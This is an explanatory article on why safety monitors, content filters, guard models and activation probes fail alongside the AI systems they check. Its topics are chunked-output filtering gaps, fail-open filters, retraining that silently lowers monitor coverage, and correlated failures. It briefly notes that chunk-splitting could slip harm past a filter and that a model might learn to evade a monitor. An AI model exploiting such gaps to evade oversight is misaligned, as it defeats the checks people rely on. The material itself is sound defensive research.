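# How safety monitors and filters fail together with the AI systems they protect

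## How monitors and filters are connected to an AI system

Many AI systems run alongside a second component that checks them. A chatbot may have a content filter, which blocks or alters text going into or out of the model. A warehouse robot may have a safety filter, which intercepts dangerous commands before they reach the motors and replaces them with safe ones. A software agent may have a monitor, which alerts staff when the agent's actions look wrong. The AI system that does the task is called the primary system. A developer can test the primary system and its checker separately, but the pair may still be unsafe even if both do well.

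Suppose a company sells a household-advice chatbot. The model's developers state that it gives a dangerous answer about once in 10,000 questions, and the company's text filter catches 98% of dangerous answers in tests on finished text. To shorten the wait for customers, the company sends each answer in 30-word pieces and runs the filter on each piece separately. The model tells a customer to scrub a sink with bleach and, in the next piece, to follow up with an acidic descaler. Each piece is ordinary cleaning advice, so the filter passes both. Together, the two products give off chlorine gas. The model kept to its stated error rate and the filter classified each piece correctly, but nobody had tested the filter on answers split into pieces.

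How a pair can fail depends on how its parts connect. Four arrangements are common.

### Content filters around a language model

The most familiar arrangement uses classifiers to check both the prompt and the model's answer. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a guide to the company's cloud service for OpenAI models, described this arrangement in October 2024. An ensemble of classifiers checked text for four categories of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and graded it on four levels of severity. Customers could adjust the level at which the filter acted. The service returned an error instead of an answer if the filter flagged the prompt. If it flagged the answer, the service cut the text and included a code to show that the filter had intervened. Microsoft described the same two outcomes in April 2026 and warned developers that the text they receive may be incomplete.

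Agents act through software tools, so a filter can check them at more points. By June 2026, Microsoft listed four: the user's input, the agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response, and the final output. The two tool checks were still in preview.

Filters differ in which parts of the input they check. In the 2024 version of Microsoft's service, the filter looked for the four harms in the latest user message, and it could search attached documents for hidden instructions only if the application had marked them as documents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, checks everything its Fable models read, including memory, search results and files, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. In both cases, a developer who changes how an application assembles its prompts also changes what the filter checks, even if the filter itself stays the same.

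When a filter blocks a request, the system can send it to another model instead of ending the conversation. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes small classifier models that detect when a user asks Fable 5 for a restricted biology task. The system then sends the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, and Opus 5 answers the user. Anthropic distinguishes these blocks from the model's own refusals, but developers receive the same stop code for both. Anyone who counts refusals without reading the accompanying category will confuse the filter's performance with the model's.

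### Monitors that alert people

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety monitor as a component that checks for violations of specific safety properties and triggers corrective action. In the alerting arrangement, the monitor checks outputs, actions or logs and raises an alarm if they look wrong. A person then takes the corrective action.

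Microsoft runs such a monitor on the same cloud service. Algorithms analyze a customer's pattern of use, such as how often harmful content appears and how severe it is. Authorized employees may then review the flagged material and confirm or correct the classification. A monitor that analyzes patterns can detect things that a filter on single messages would miss, but by then the system has already answered many of the requests in the pattern.

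An alert also helps only if its recipient can act on it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn over Arizona. The aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned of the altitude and then commanded the pilot to pull up, while his instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for him to recover. The warnings were all correct, but the pilot was unconscious and could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) saved him because it could act without a person. It leveled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

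### Safety filters that correct commands

A safety filter sits between the primary controller and the machine. At each moment it reads the machine's state (its position, speed and so on) and the controller's command, then outputs the command that the motors or control surfaces receive. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the filter should keep the machine within its safety limits and, as far as that allows, stay close to the controller's command. If that command is already safe, the filter passes it on unchanged.

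A filter has to keep the machine within its limits at every later moment as well as now. A car that has not yet hit a wall is within its limits, but it may already be too close to stop. If its distance from the wall is d, its speed v and its strongest braking a, it can stop in time only if v² ≤ 2ad. At 20 meters per second, with braking of 8 meters per second squared, it needs 25 meters, so a filter that first acts 20 meters from the wall can't prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that break no rule now from the smaller set of states from which the machine can go on obeying the rules. The filter has to keep the machine inside the smaller set.

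That calculation depends on an accurate value of a. Suppose a wet road halves a to 4. The car now needs 50 meters to stop, but a filter that still uses the dry-road value will accept a distance of 30 meters. Hobbs and colleagues state that a guarantee derived from a model becomes invalid when the real machine deviates significantly from the model.

### Simplex: switching to a verified fallback

The Simplex architecture is a related design, but it replaces the whole controller instead of adjusting the command. The primary controller is designed for performance and may be a neural network that engineers can't fully verify by traditional methods. The fallback is a simpler controller that they can verify. A monitor checks whether the system is about to violate a safety boundary, and a decision module uses a switching rule to choose which controller's commands to send to the machine.

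Auto GCAS works this way, with the human pilot as the primary controller. The system keeps predicting the path that the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and it takes over when that path, with a buffer added, would meet the terrain. On the F-16 the fallback is a single maneuver: roll to wings level and pull up at five times the force of gravity. Engineers can verify one fixed maneuver in advance, and pilots recognize it from their own training. (There is another school, which leaves the fallback unverified. The fallback then only proposes escape paths, the monitor checks each one, and if no new path passes the check, the machine follows the last one that did.)

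Simplex is appealing largely because it reduces what engineers have to prove. Hobbs and colleagues argue that if the checking parts are right, the machine stays safe whatever the primary controller does, so engineers don't have to repeat the verification when that controller changes. This argument is correct within the limits of the model, and it is a serious reason to doubt that monitors and primary systems must fail together. The guarantee still depends on accurate measurements, a faithful model of the machine and a fallback that is available when needed. Hobbs and colleagues also want some independent confidence in the primary controller, with the filter adding to that confidence.

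A guard model is a machine-learned classifier, often itself a language model, that serves as a filter or monitor. When its developers report that it catches 98% of harmful answers, they have measured that rate on a particular collection of texts. A different primary model will write different texts, so the guard model isn't guaranteed to catch the same share of its harmful answers.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, describes rerouting that resembles Simplex. When a classifier declines a request, the service runs it again on another model. But the second model has not been formally verified, and it may also refuse. If it is overloaded, the original refusal stands, so Anthropic advises developers to set the fallback's limits according to how many refusals they expect. After one switch, even one caused by a false alarm, later requests in the conversation that allow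 a fallback usually go straight to the second model for about an hour.

### Coverage, false alarms and delay

Three quantities describe how well a monitor works. Suppose a monitor watches 10,000 runs of a software agent with access to a company's databases. In 100 of the runs, the agent starts deleting records that it should keep. The damage becomes permanent after 12 minutes, and the engineer on duty needs 5 minutes to stop a run, so the monitor has to raise an alarm within the first 7 minutes.

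| | Alarm within 7 minutes | Later alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous runs | 80 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | 198 (at any time) | – | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Coverage is the share of the primary system's hazardous failures that the monitor detects and averts, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Counting every alarm on a hazardous run would give 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Detection delay is the time between the start of the hazard and the alarm, and it determines whether a detected run is counted in the first column or the second. If the engineer needs 8 minutes at night, an alarm has to come within 4, and coverage may drop even though the monitor hasn't changed.

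Even with a false-alarm rate of 2%, 198 of the 288 alarms, or 69%, are false because harmless runs outnumber hazardous ones by 99 to 1.

A more sensitive monitor usually misses fewer hazards but raises more false alarms, and the right balance depends on the system around it. Hobbs and colleagues compare elevator doors with fighter aircraft. An elevator door sensor should almost never miss a person, and false alarms matter less because people can take the stairs if the doors stop. The developers of Auto GCAS, an automatic system that keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, worried more about false alarms, because one pilot told them that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In 1995 they had pilots dive toward the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, they counted an automatic recovery as nuisance-free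 if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026, it reported an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. For harmful and dual-use research content, Anthropic reports only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger". This is good evidence that the update reduced false alarms, but it doesn't show whether the classifier now misses more harmful or dual-use content.

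A monitor's measured error rate depends on the test cases used. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) discusses detectors that raise an alarm when an input is unlike anything in the training data. An estimate of their error rate holds only if the unfamiliar inputs in the test resemble those the detector will encounter in use, and nobody can check that before deployment.

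### When the monitor itself breaks

When a monitor crashes, loses its sensors or runs out of time, the system may let everything through (failing open) or stop everything (failing closed).

As of October 2024, Microsoft's text filter failed open. Microsoft told developers that a request would complete without filtering if the filter was down or could not finish in time. The response carried the ordinary success code, and only an error message in a separate field showed that no check had taken place.

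How much a filter's failures reduce its coverage depends on which requests go unchecked. Suppose a filter has 90% coverage when it runs but fails on 1% of all requests. If the failures are unrelated to content, coverage falls only to 89.1%. But suppose the filter times out mainly on long answers, and dangerous instructions tend to be long. If it times out on 20% of the dangerous answers, coverage falls to 72%, while the operator's dashboard still shows the filter working 99% of the time.

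Failing closed avoids this, but it turns every fault in the filter into an outage. That may be acceptable for a chatbot. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and Auto GCAS fails open, making no automatic recovery while a subsystem it relies on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues explain that with a faulty navigation unit, the system might otherwise roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The designers therefore ranked their requirements with "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions last.

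### What makes a failure coupled

Safety engineers have long distinguished the reliability of a system's parts from the safety of the whole system. The textbook chapter *Safety* lists unanticipated interactions as one cause of accidents, even when each component works as specified. It gives an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve can make the system safer even with thinner walls.

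A coupled failure arises from the interaction between the primary system and its monitor, and a test of either one alone would not show it. The bleach case is an example because the filter never received the two halves of the answer together. If it had received the complete answer, with both products in it, and passed it, that would have been an ordinary classifier error, one of the 2% that the company's own test had already revealed. More training data might fix an ordinary error, but it would do little for a filter that receives the answer in separate parts.

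The bleach case also involved no attacker. Ferreira and colleagues treat adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately modified to make a model fail, as a separate threat because they are likely to fool general-purpose monitors too. The distinction is not always clear, since someone who learns that the filter reads 30-word pieces can ask for answers whose danger spans more than one piece. But the filter has this weakness even without an attacker, and ordinary customers can run into it by accident.

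Coupled failures come in several kinds. A developer may replace the primary system but keep a monitor tuned to the old one. The two may make the same errors, so the monitor fails in exactly the cases where the primary system goes wrong. A correct alarm may come too late to help, or an intervention may disturb the system it protects and create a new hazard. If training rewards the primary system for avoiding alarms, or the monitor's decisions affect what data developers collect, the two may adapt to each other in ways that hide failures. Protection that works in one operating mode may also be missing or wrong in another, such as manual driving or recovery from a fault.

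## When the protected system changes and the monitor does not

Developers often retrain or replace a primary system and keep its old monitor. A short formula seems to justify this:

accident rate = rate of hazardous failures × (1 − coverage)

The rate of hazardous failures describes the primary system, and coverage seems to describe the monitor, so a company can measure the two separately. Suppose a self-driving car creates a hazard once in 100,000 kilometers and its monitor averts 99% of hazards. Together, these rates give one accident in 10 million kilometers. The company would have to drive about 300 million kilometers to check that figure by observing 30 accidents, but only 3 million to observe 30 hazards, and it can measure coverage in a simulator. After retraining the driving system, it would measure the hazard rate again and reuse the old coverage figure.

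*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) describes this argument and rejects it. The formula is correct if both numbers come from the same pair of primary system and monitor. But the monitor's coverage depends on which failures the primary system produces, and retraining the primary system changes those failures.

### Why coverage depends on the primary system

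Suppose the car creates 100 hazards in a million kilometers. In 90 of them it brakes too late behind a slower vehicle, and the monitor averts 95% of the crashes by braking hard. In the other 10 it pulls out in front of a vehicle coming from the side, and braking averts only 20% of the crashes. The company then retrains the driver, which learns to brake in time in most cases. The table shows two possible results.

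| Per million kilometers | Late braking | Pulling out | All hazards | Accidents | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 90 | 10 | 100 | 12.5 | 87.5% |
| After, pulling out as often as before | 10 | 10 | 20 | 8.5 | 57.5% |
| After, pulling out more often | 10 | 18 | 28 | 14.9 | 46.8% |

Coverage falls sharply in both cases because retraining mostly removed hazards that the monitor handled well. Lower coverage alone does no harm, and in the middle row the car is safer than before. In the last row, the driver creates 72% fewer hazards, but the car has 19% more accidents. A company that reused the old coverage of 87.5% would expect only 3.5 accidents in that row.

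*Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) analyzes the general case of any program with a checker. It treats development as a random draw in which one specification can lead to many different primary systems, each with its own faults. Two of these systems may receive the same inputs but give the monitor different outputs to check. A monitor's coverage is therefore defined only for a particular primary system, or for the range of systems that development might produce.

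Their model also gives the size of the error. Let p be the primary system's overall probability of failure and m the monitor's coverage averaged over all the situations the system meets. Then

probability of an undetected failure = p × (1 − m) − cov(θ, C)

where θ is the primary system's probability of failing in a particular situation and C is the monitor's coverage in that situation. The covariance, cov(θ, C), is negative if the primary system tends to fail where the monitor is weak.

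For example, suppose half of a car's trips are by day and half by night. By day the driver fails on 1 trip in 1,000 and the monitor catches 90% of the failures. By night it fails on 9 in 1,000 and the monitor catches 50%. A tester who averages the two coverage figures gets 70%, and the average failure rate is 5 in 1,000, so the simple product gives 1.5 undetected failures per 1,000 trips. The true figure is 2.3, because most failures happen at night. The covariance is −0.8 per 1,000, which accounts for the difference. (Why a system and its monitor should have trouble with the same cases is a separate question.)

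The covariance can also be positive, and then the simple product overstates the danger. Popov and Strigini point out that nobody knows the sign of the covariance in advance, so the product doesn't give a cautious estimate.

Coverage does carry over if the monitor catches every failure, or the same share of every kind, because the mix of failures then makes no difference. It should also carry over if the mix stays the same, as in Popov and Strigini's example of computer faults caused by cosmic rays. Engineers can expose a computer to stronger radiation of the same type and count how many of the resulting errors its checker catches. The stronger radiation produces more faults but should not change their proportions, so the measured coverage should hold in normal use. Retraining is meant to change which failures occur, so coverage measured beforehand may not hold afterward.

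A new primary system cannot make the combined system less safe if it succeeds in every situation where the old one did. Retraining a neural network does not guarantee that it will. Retraining may fix a fault that the monitor always caught and introduce one that the monitor always misses.

### The driving experiment

Terrosi and colleagues wanted to know whether this could happen in practice, and they found no earlier study of how training a component affects its monitor. They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their primary system was a neural network that learned by trial and error to turn sensor input directly into driving commands.

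The monitor used no machine learning. It read a simulated LiDAR, a sensor that maps its surroundings with laser light, and compared two successive scans to estimate the distance and relative speed of obstacles ahead. If the car came too close to an obstacle to stop safely, the monitor braked. The driver used different sensors from the monitor, which is good engineering practice.

Five checkpoints of the driver, saved at different stages of its training, each drove the same 2,400 scenarios. The scenarios combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four settings of the simulator's random numbers. The default traffic was 15 vehicles and 30 pedestrians. The other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

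Measuring coverage required some care. If the researchers had simply repeated each trip with the monitor on, an early false alarm might have slowed the car, and it might never have reached the situation in which it had crashed. They therefore ran each trip in two steps:

1. The driver made the trip without the monitor until it arrived or crashed, and the researchers recorded all its actions.
2. They replayed the same actions with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. They counted earlier alarms as false. If the car avoided the crash, they ended the run and recorded a success.

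They chose two seconds to allow for the car's top speed of 50 kilometers per hour, the reaction time and the braking distance.

The harm was greatest with twice the usual number of vehicles:

| Checkpoint | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.2784 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.1725 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.2204 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.2133 |
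| 5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.2040 |

From checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 5, the driver's own crash rate fell by 26%, from 0.69 to 0.51 per kilometer. The monitor's code did not change, but its coverage fell from 0.75 to 0.60, so the crash rate with the monitor rose by 18%, from 0.1725 to 0.204 per kilometer.

How much coverage could the car have lost before this happened? To match the earlier rate, the coverage c at checkpoint 5 had to satisfy

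0.51 × (1 − c) = 0.1725

which gives c ≈ 0.66. The better driver left room for coverage to fall by about 9 percentage points, and it fell by 15.

The rate with the monitor also rose from checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 5 at the other three traffic levels. In default traffic it rose only from 0.120 to 0.125, which could be due to rounding in the published figures. The increase was larger with twice the pedestrians (0.130 to 0.147) and with twice the pedestrians and vehicles (0.192 to 0.220). With twice the pedestrians, the rate with the monitor also rose between checkpoints 3 and 4, from 0.204 to 0.218, even though the driver's own rate fell from 0.68 to 0.64.

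A development team could easily have missed the problem. The car with its monitor improved at every traffic level from checkpoint 4 to checkpoint 5, so a team that compared each version only with the previous one would have approved checkpoint 5. The monitor's false-alarm rate would not have revealed the problem either, since with twice the vehicles it was 0.9% at checkpoint 2 and 0.8% at checkpoint 5.

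Terrosi and colleagues also calculated the crash rate expected under the standard argument. Averaged over the four traffic levels, the car with its monitor had 0.154 crashes per kilometer at checkpoint 2 and 0.174 at checkpoint 5. Combining the new driver's crash rate with the old coverage gives 0.107 for checkpoint 5, which is 39% too low. The company would have announced a large improvement, although the rate had risen by 13%.

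These results may not apply to real cars, because the simulated car was very immature. Even at checkpoint 5, it crashed about once every two kilometers without the monitor in the traffic shown above. The researchers needed many crashes to count, but a mature car has few, and its crashes may be of quite different kinds. Five checkpoints are also too few to show how often retraining makes a car less safe. The counts ignored severity, so a slow collision with a fence counted as much as a fast one with a pedestrian.

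The replay method also prevented the monitor from causing crashes, because the monitor could brake only when a crash was already coming. On a real road, needless hard braking may cause a rear-end collision. A better driver might also learn bold maneuvers that it can complete safely but that trigger the monitor. The experiment left out both dangers, so it may understate how much a monitor's benefit can change.

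Terrosi and colleagues present their numbers as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is. That seems right to me, since the numbers come from five checkpoints.

 

There seems to be no published replication since 2022, so nobody knows how often the reversal would occur with a well-trained driver. But the experiment is enough to refute an argument that assumes the reversal can't happen. The reversal also occurred without the driver learning to evade the monitor. Such learning is a further danger when developers use a monitor's alarms in training.

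### Monitors built around one version

A safety filter that checks every command against a model of the machine is less exposed to this problem. Within the limits of that model, it can block even the kinds of unsafe command that appear only after the controller is retrained, so the Simplex argument still holds unless the machine itself changes.

Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, using a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. A neural network proposed the commands, and a safety filter corrected them to keep the vehicle farther from each obstacle than its braking distance. Braking distance grows in proportion to mass, so a heavy load, like a wet road, makes the vehicle need more room to stop than an outdated filter allows.

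When Stolz and colleagues changed the vehicle's mass or braking without updating the filter, collisions followed. Updating the filter eliminated them. Engineers could instead give the filter a wide safety margin from the start, but a margin wide enough for large changes would make the vehicle overly cautious. The researchers prefer to link the filter to the engineering models of the vehicle, so that a recorded change in mass automatically updates the filter. This works for changes that someone records, so brake wear would also have to be entered in the models.

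The neural network has no single number for mass that engineers can correct. It learned to drive the old vehicle with the old filter, so it may reach its goal less often after the update. Stolz and colleagues therefore retest it and retrain it if it performs too poorly.

Other monitors depend on a particular primary system because of how developers train them. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, built a monitor for a neural network that reads road signs. They added different amounts of haze and blur to a set of pictures and measured the network's accuracy at each combination. Above 70% accuracy, the car could drive normally. Between 40% and 70% it had to slow down, and below 40% it had to stop driving itself. They then trained the monitor to predict from a picture which of the three levels applied.

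The monitor's training labels record what one sign reader could do. Suppose that reader scores 35% in thick haze, and the developers replace it with one that scores 75% in haze but only 30% on blurred pictures that the old one could read. The old monitor will stop the car unnecessarily in haze and let it drive normally with a blurred camera. The safety process from Vardal and colleagues addresses this by having developers recreate the monitor when they retrain the model.

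### Guard models and the text they check

A company that replaces its chatbot's language model often keeps the guard model, whose test results may not hold for the new model's answers.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) tested nine guard models and compared their results on answers from different language models. One of its measures was calibration, which is how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. If a guard model is 95% confident in each of 100 decisions but gets only 75 right, its confidence is 20 percentage points too high. To calculate the expected calibration error, the researchers grouped decisions by confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each gap by the size of its group.

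For Llama Guard 2, this error was 5.8% on answers from the model Qwen and 39.4% on answers from Zephyr. For a guard model based on Mistral, it ranged from 3.0% on Qwen's answers to 30.1% on Solar's. If a company blocks answers above a certain confidence, or sends uncertain ones to a person, a cutoff that works well for one language model may be wrong for its replacement.

Liu and colleagues also reported F1, a score that combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Llama Guard 3 scored 60.0 on answers from Llama 2 and 91.2 on answers from Starling. Differences in F1 are harder to interpret, because F1 also depends on what share of the answers are harmful. Suppose a guard model catches 90% of harmful answers and raises false alarms on 5% of harmless ones. If half the answers are harmful, its F1 is about 92. If only 5% are harmful, its F1 is about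 63, even though it catches harmful answers and raises false alarms at the same rates. A low score on a cautious model's answers may therefore reflect how rarely that model gives harmful ones.

The language models in that comparison are now old, but later work suggests the same thing. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), five guard models judged 54,179 answers from eight language models. The answers affected the guard models differently depending on which language model wrote them.

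Their main experiment tested a change that leaves the language model itself unchanged. Many companies add a search step to a chatbot, which finds documents related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. If the guard model reads the whole prompt, it now reads those documents too. They gave each guard model the same question and answer twice, once with five Wikipedia passages and once without. The passages were harmless, so the verdict should have stayed the same, but it changed in 8.4% of cases on average and in about 15% for the worst guard model.

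The researchers checked 150 of the changed verdicts by hand and found that 64% had gone from correct to wrong. The sample is small, with 30 cases for each guard model, but it suggests that the added documents did more harm than good. A single document was enough to cause most of the effect. A developer who adds a search step may therefore reduce the guard model's coverage without changing either model.

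### Classifiers that read a model's internal activations

Some monitors read a model's reasoning as well as its final text. An upgrade may weaken these monitors too. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was less monitorable. Other monitors read activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text. A small classifier called a probe can learn to use these numbers to detect harmful requests, for example. Probes need less computation than a second language model and add little delay, but they depend closely on the model that produced the activations.

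Duan (2026) tested this dependence in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* The study trained probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan then updated the models and measured the unchanged probes again.

He measured each probe's AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive example than to a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. He counted a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more as a big drop, and a probe with an AUC below 0.70 as unusable. Each test used one combination of model, probe type, update, network layer and training data sample.

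| Update | Tests | Big drop | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (storing the model's numbers less precisely) | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA (fine-tuning through a small set of added weights) | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, with the added weights merged into the model | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA (the same kind of fine-tuning on a quantized model) | 240 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Quantization mostly left the probes working. It is meant to keep the model's behavior the same, while fine-tuning is meant to change it. The type of probe also mattered. Across all the updates, 57% of tests on personal-information probes showed a big drop, compared with 8% of tests on probes that distinguish unsafe requests from similar safe ones.

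A small fall in AUC can hide a larger fall in the share of harmful requests a monitor catches. For the harmful-request probes, the median fall in AUC was only 0.024, but the median fall in the share caught was 10 percentage points when the false-alarm rate was held at 1%.

The updated models had usually kept the information the probes needed. New probes that Duan trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. A probe measures where an activation lies along one fixed direction. Suppose harmful and harmless requests lie 10 units apart along that direction. If fine-tuning turns the line between them by 60 degrees, they are still 10 units apart, but the old probe measures a gap of only 10 × cos 60°, or 5 units. The two groups' scores then overlap more, so the probe makes more mistakes.

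This explanation also suggests a repair that needs no new labeled data. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models, calculated a mapping from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. In a further 216 tests, 111 probes needed repair, and the mapping repaired all of them by his lenient standard, which a probe met if it regained half its loss or its AUC rose above 0.70. The personal-information probes did much better than that, returning to an AUC of about 0.86, roughly their original level. The method requires the developer to keep the old model, or at least its activations on a set of prompts.

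*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) supports the main result. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on just 256 examples of refusals lowered the performance of standard probes by 8.1 points, while quantization alone caused no comparable drop. The results for QLoRA differ, however. It did the most damage in Duan's tests but less than ordinary LoRA in this paper's. A developer therefore can't rely on a fixed list of safe and unsafe kinds of fine-tuning.

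The same study tested probes that compare each activation with those of a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors. On Qwen2.5-7B, the version with one global set of anchors lost only 0.1 to 1.2 points on average after the updates. This is promising, but the evidence on outdated probes still comes mainly from small open models. Duan recommends checking probes again after any fine-tuning, because a probe that has stopped working still produces scores, with no sign of the fault.

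## When the system and its monitor make the same mistakes

A monitor adds little protection if it fails in the same cases as the primary system. Companies often try to avoid this by giving the two jobs to different teams or by buying the monitor from another supplier. The teams then can't copy each other's errors, but parts of the problem may be hard for any team. A driving system and its monitor may both do badly in fog even if their developers have never met. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two components fail in the same case for a shared reason. The reason may be a shared part, such as a camera, or only a shared difficulty, such as fog.

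### Why separate development is not enough

Suppose a primary system fails on 1% of inputs, and its monitor misses 10% of failures when testers spread those failures evenly over all inputs. If the two failed independently, a failure would get past the monitor on 0.1% of inputs (1% × 10%). Now suppose one input in ten is hard for both.

| | Share of inputs | Primary system fails | Monitor would miss a failure | Both fail |
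|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard inputs | 10% | 8% | 55% | 4.4% |
| Other inputs | 90% | 0.22% | 5% | 0.011% |
| All inputs | 100% | 1% | 10% | 0.45% |

The averages are the same as before, but failures now get past the monitor on about 0.45% of inputs, more than four times as often. About 80% of the primary system's failures happen on hard inputs, where the monitor is weakest, so the monitor misses 45% of all the primary system's failures instead of 10%.

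Within each row, the two components still fail independently (8% × 55% = 4.4%). Their failures become dependent when the kind of input is unknown, because a failure by the primary system is evidence that the input was hard, and the monitor is more likely to fail on hard inputs.

Written with the monitor's misses instead of its coverage, Popov and Strigini's formula for undetected failures has a plus sign before the covariance:

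probability that both fail = E[θ] × E[μ] + cov(θ, μ)

where θ is still the primary system's probability of failing on a particular input, μ is the monitor's probability of missing a failure there, and E is the average over all inputs. In the example, the covariance adds 0.35% to the 0.1% that independence predicts.

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) developed the original model for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. It treats each program as a random draw from those a team might have written, and defines an input's difficulty as the share of those programs that would fail on it. For two programs drawn in the same way, the covariance of their failures equals the variance of difficulty across inputs. The programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, and otherwise they fail together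 more often than independence would predict. In a small example from *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), one program fails on 0.58% of uses and two separately written programs both fail on 0.37%, compared with 0.0034% if their failures were independent.

A monitor does a different job from the primary system, so it may find different inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods, where the inputs that are difficult under one method may not be difficult under another. They derived the covariance formula above. The covariance can be negative, which means the two programs fail together less often than independence predicts. But Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming this in a real application.

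### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to get very reliable software through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the programs vote. The expected gain depended on the programs failing independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

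Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same requirements. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students agreed not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out common faults. The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its outputs with those of a trusted program.

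Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But 1,255 inputs caused more than one program to fail, compared with about 127 expected from the individual failure rates if the programs had failed independently. Two of those inputs each caused eight programs to fail. The test statistic was 100.5, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not always after rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different arrangements. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another fail on 37 of the same inputs. Every shared fault the researchers found in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

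Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students disputed the result. They objected that the programmers were students working on a small problem, with too little testing and no strict development process. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and cited their own study of six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

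About five years after first presenting their results, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments for which failure rates were published. The six-program study had counted identical faults, but programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. Its specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, so the programmers had less room to design their programs differently.

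The best answer to the critics was a replication, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities. It also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, and one of the critics had taken part in it. The critics may still have been right that a better development process reduces shared failures, but they had no experiment that showed it. Both studies used student programmers, and the programs in the original experiment had at most about 1,000 lines, so neither shows how large the effect is in industrial software.

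Adding programs still improved reliability on average in the experiment. A single program failed on an average of about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority vote of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. Littlewood and colleagues add that the results varied widely, and some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

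Whether components fail independently matters most when a company wants to claim very high reliability. To be 99% confident that a system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, engineers need about 4,600 tests without a failure. For one in a million, they need about 4.6 million. Testing two components to one in 1,000 each and multiplying the failure rates would take far fewer tests, but it assumes independence. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify this assumption at the reliability levels that life-critical software requires.

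### Shared errors among language models

A company may use one developer's language model to check another's. Since 2025, several groups have measured how often such models make the same mistakes, mostly on questions with known answers.

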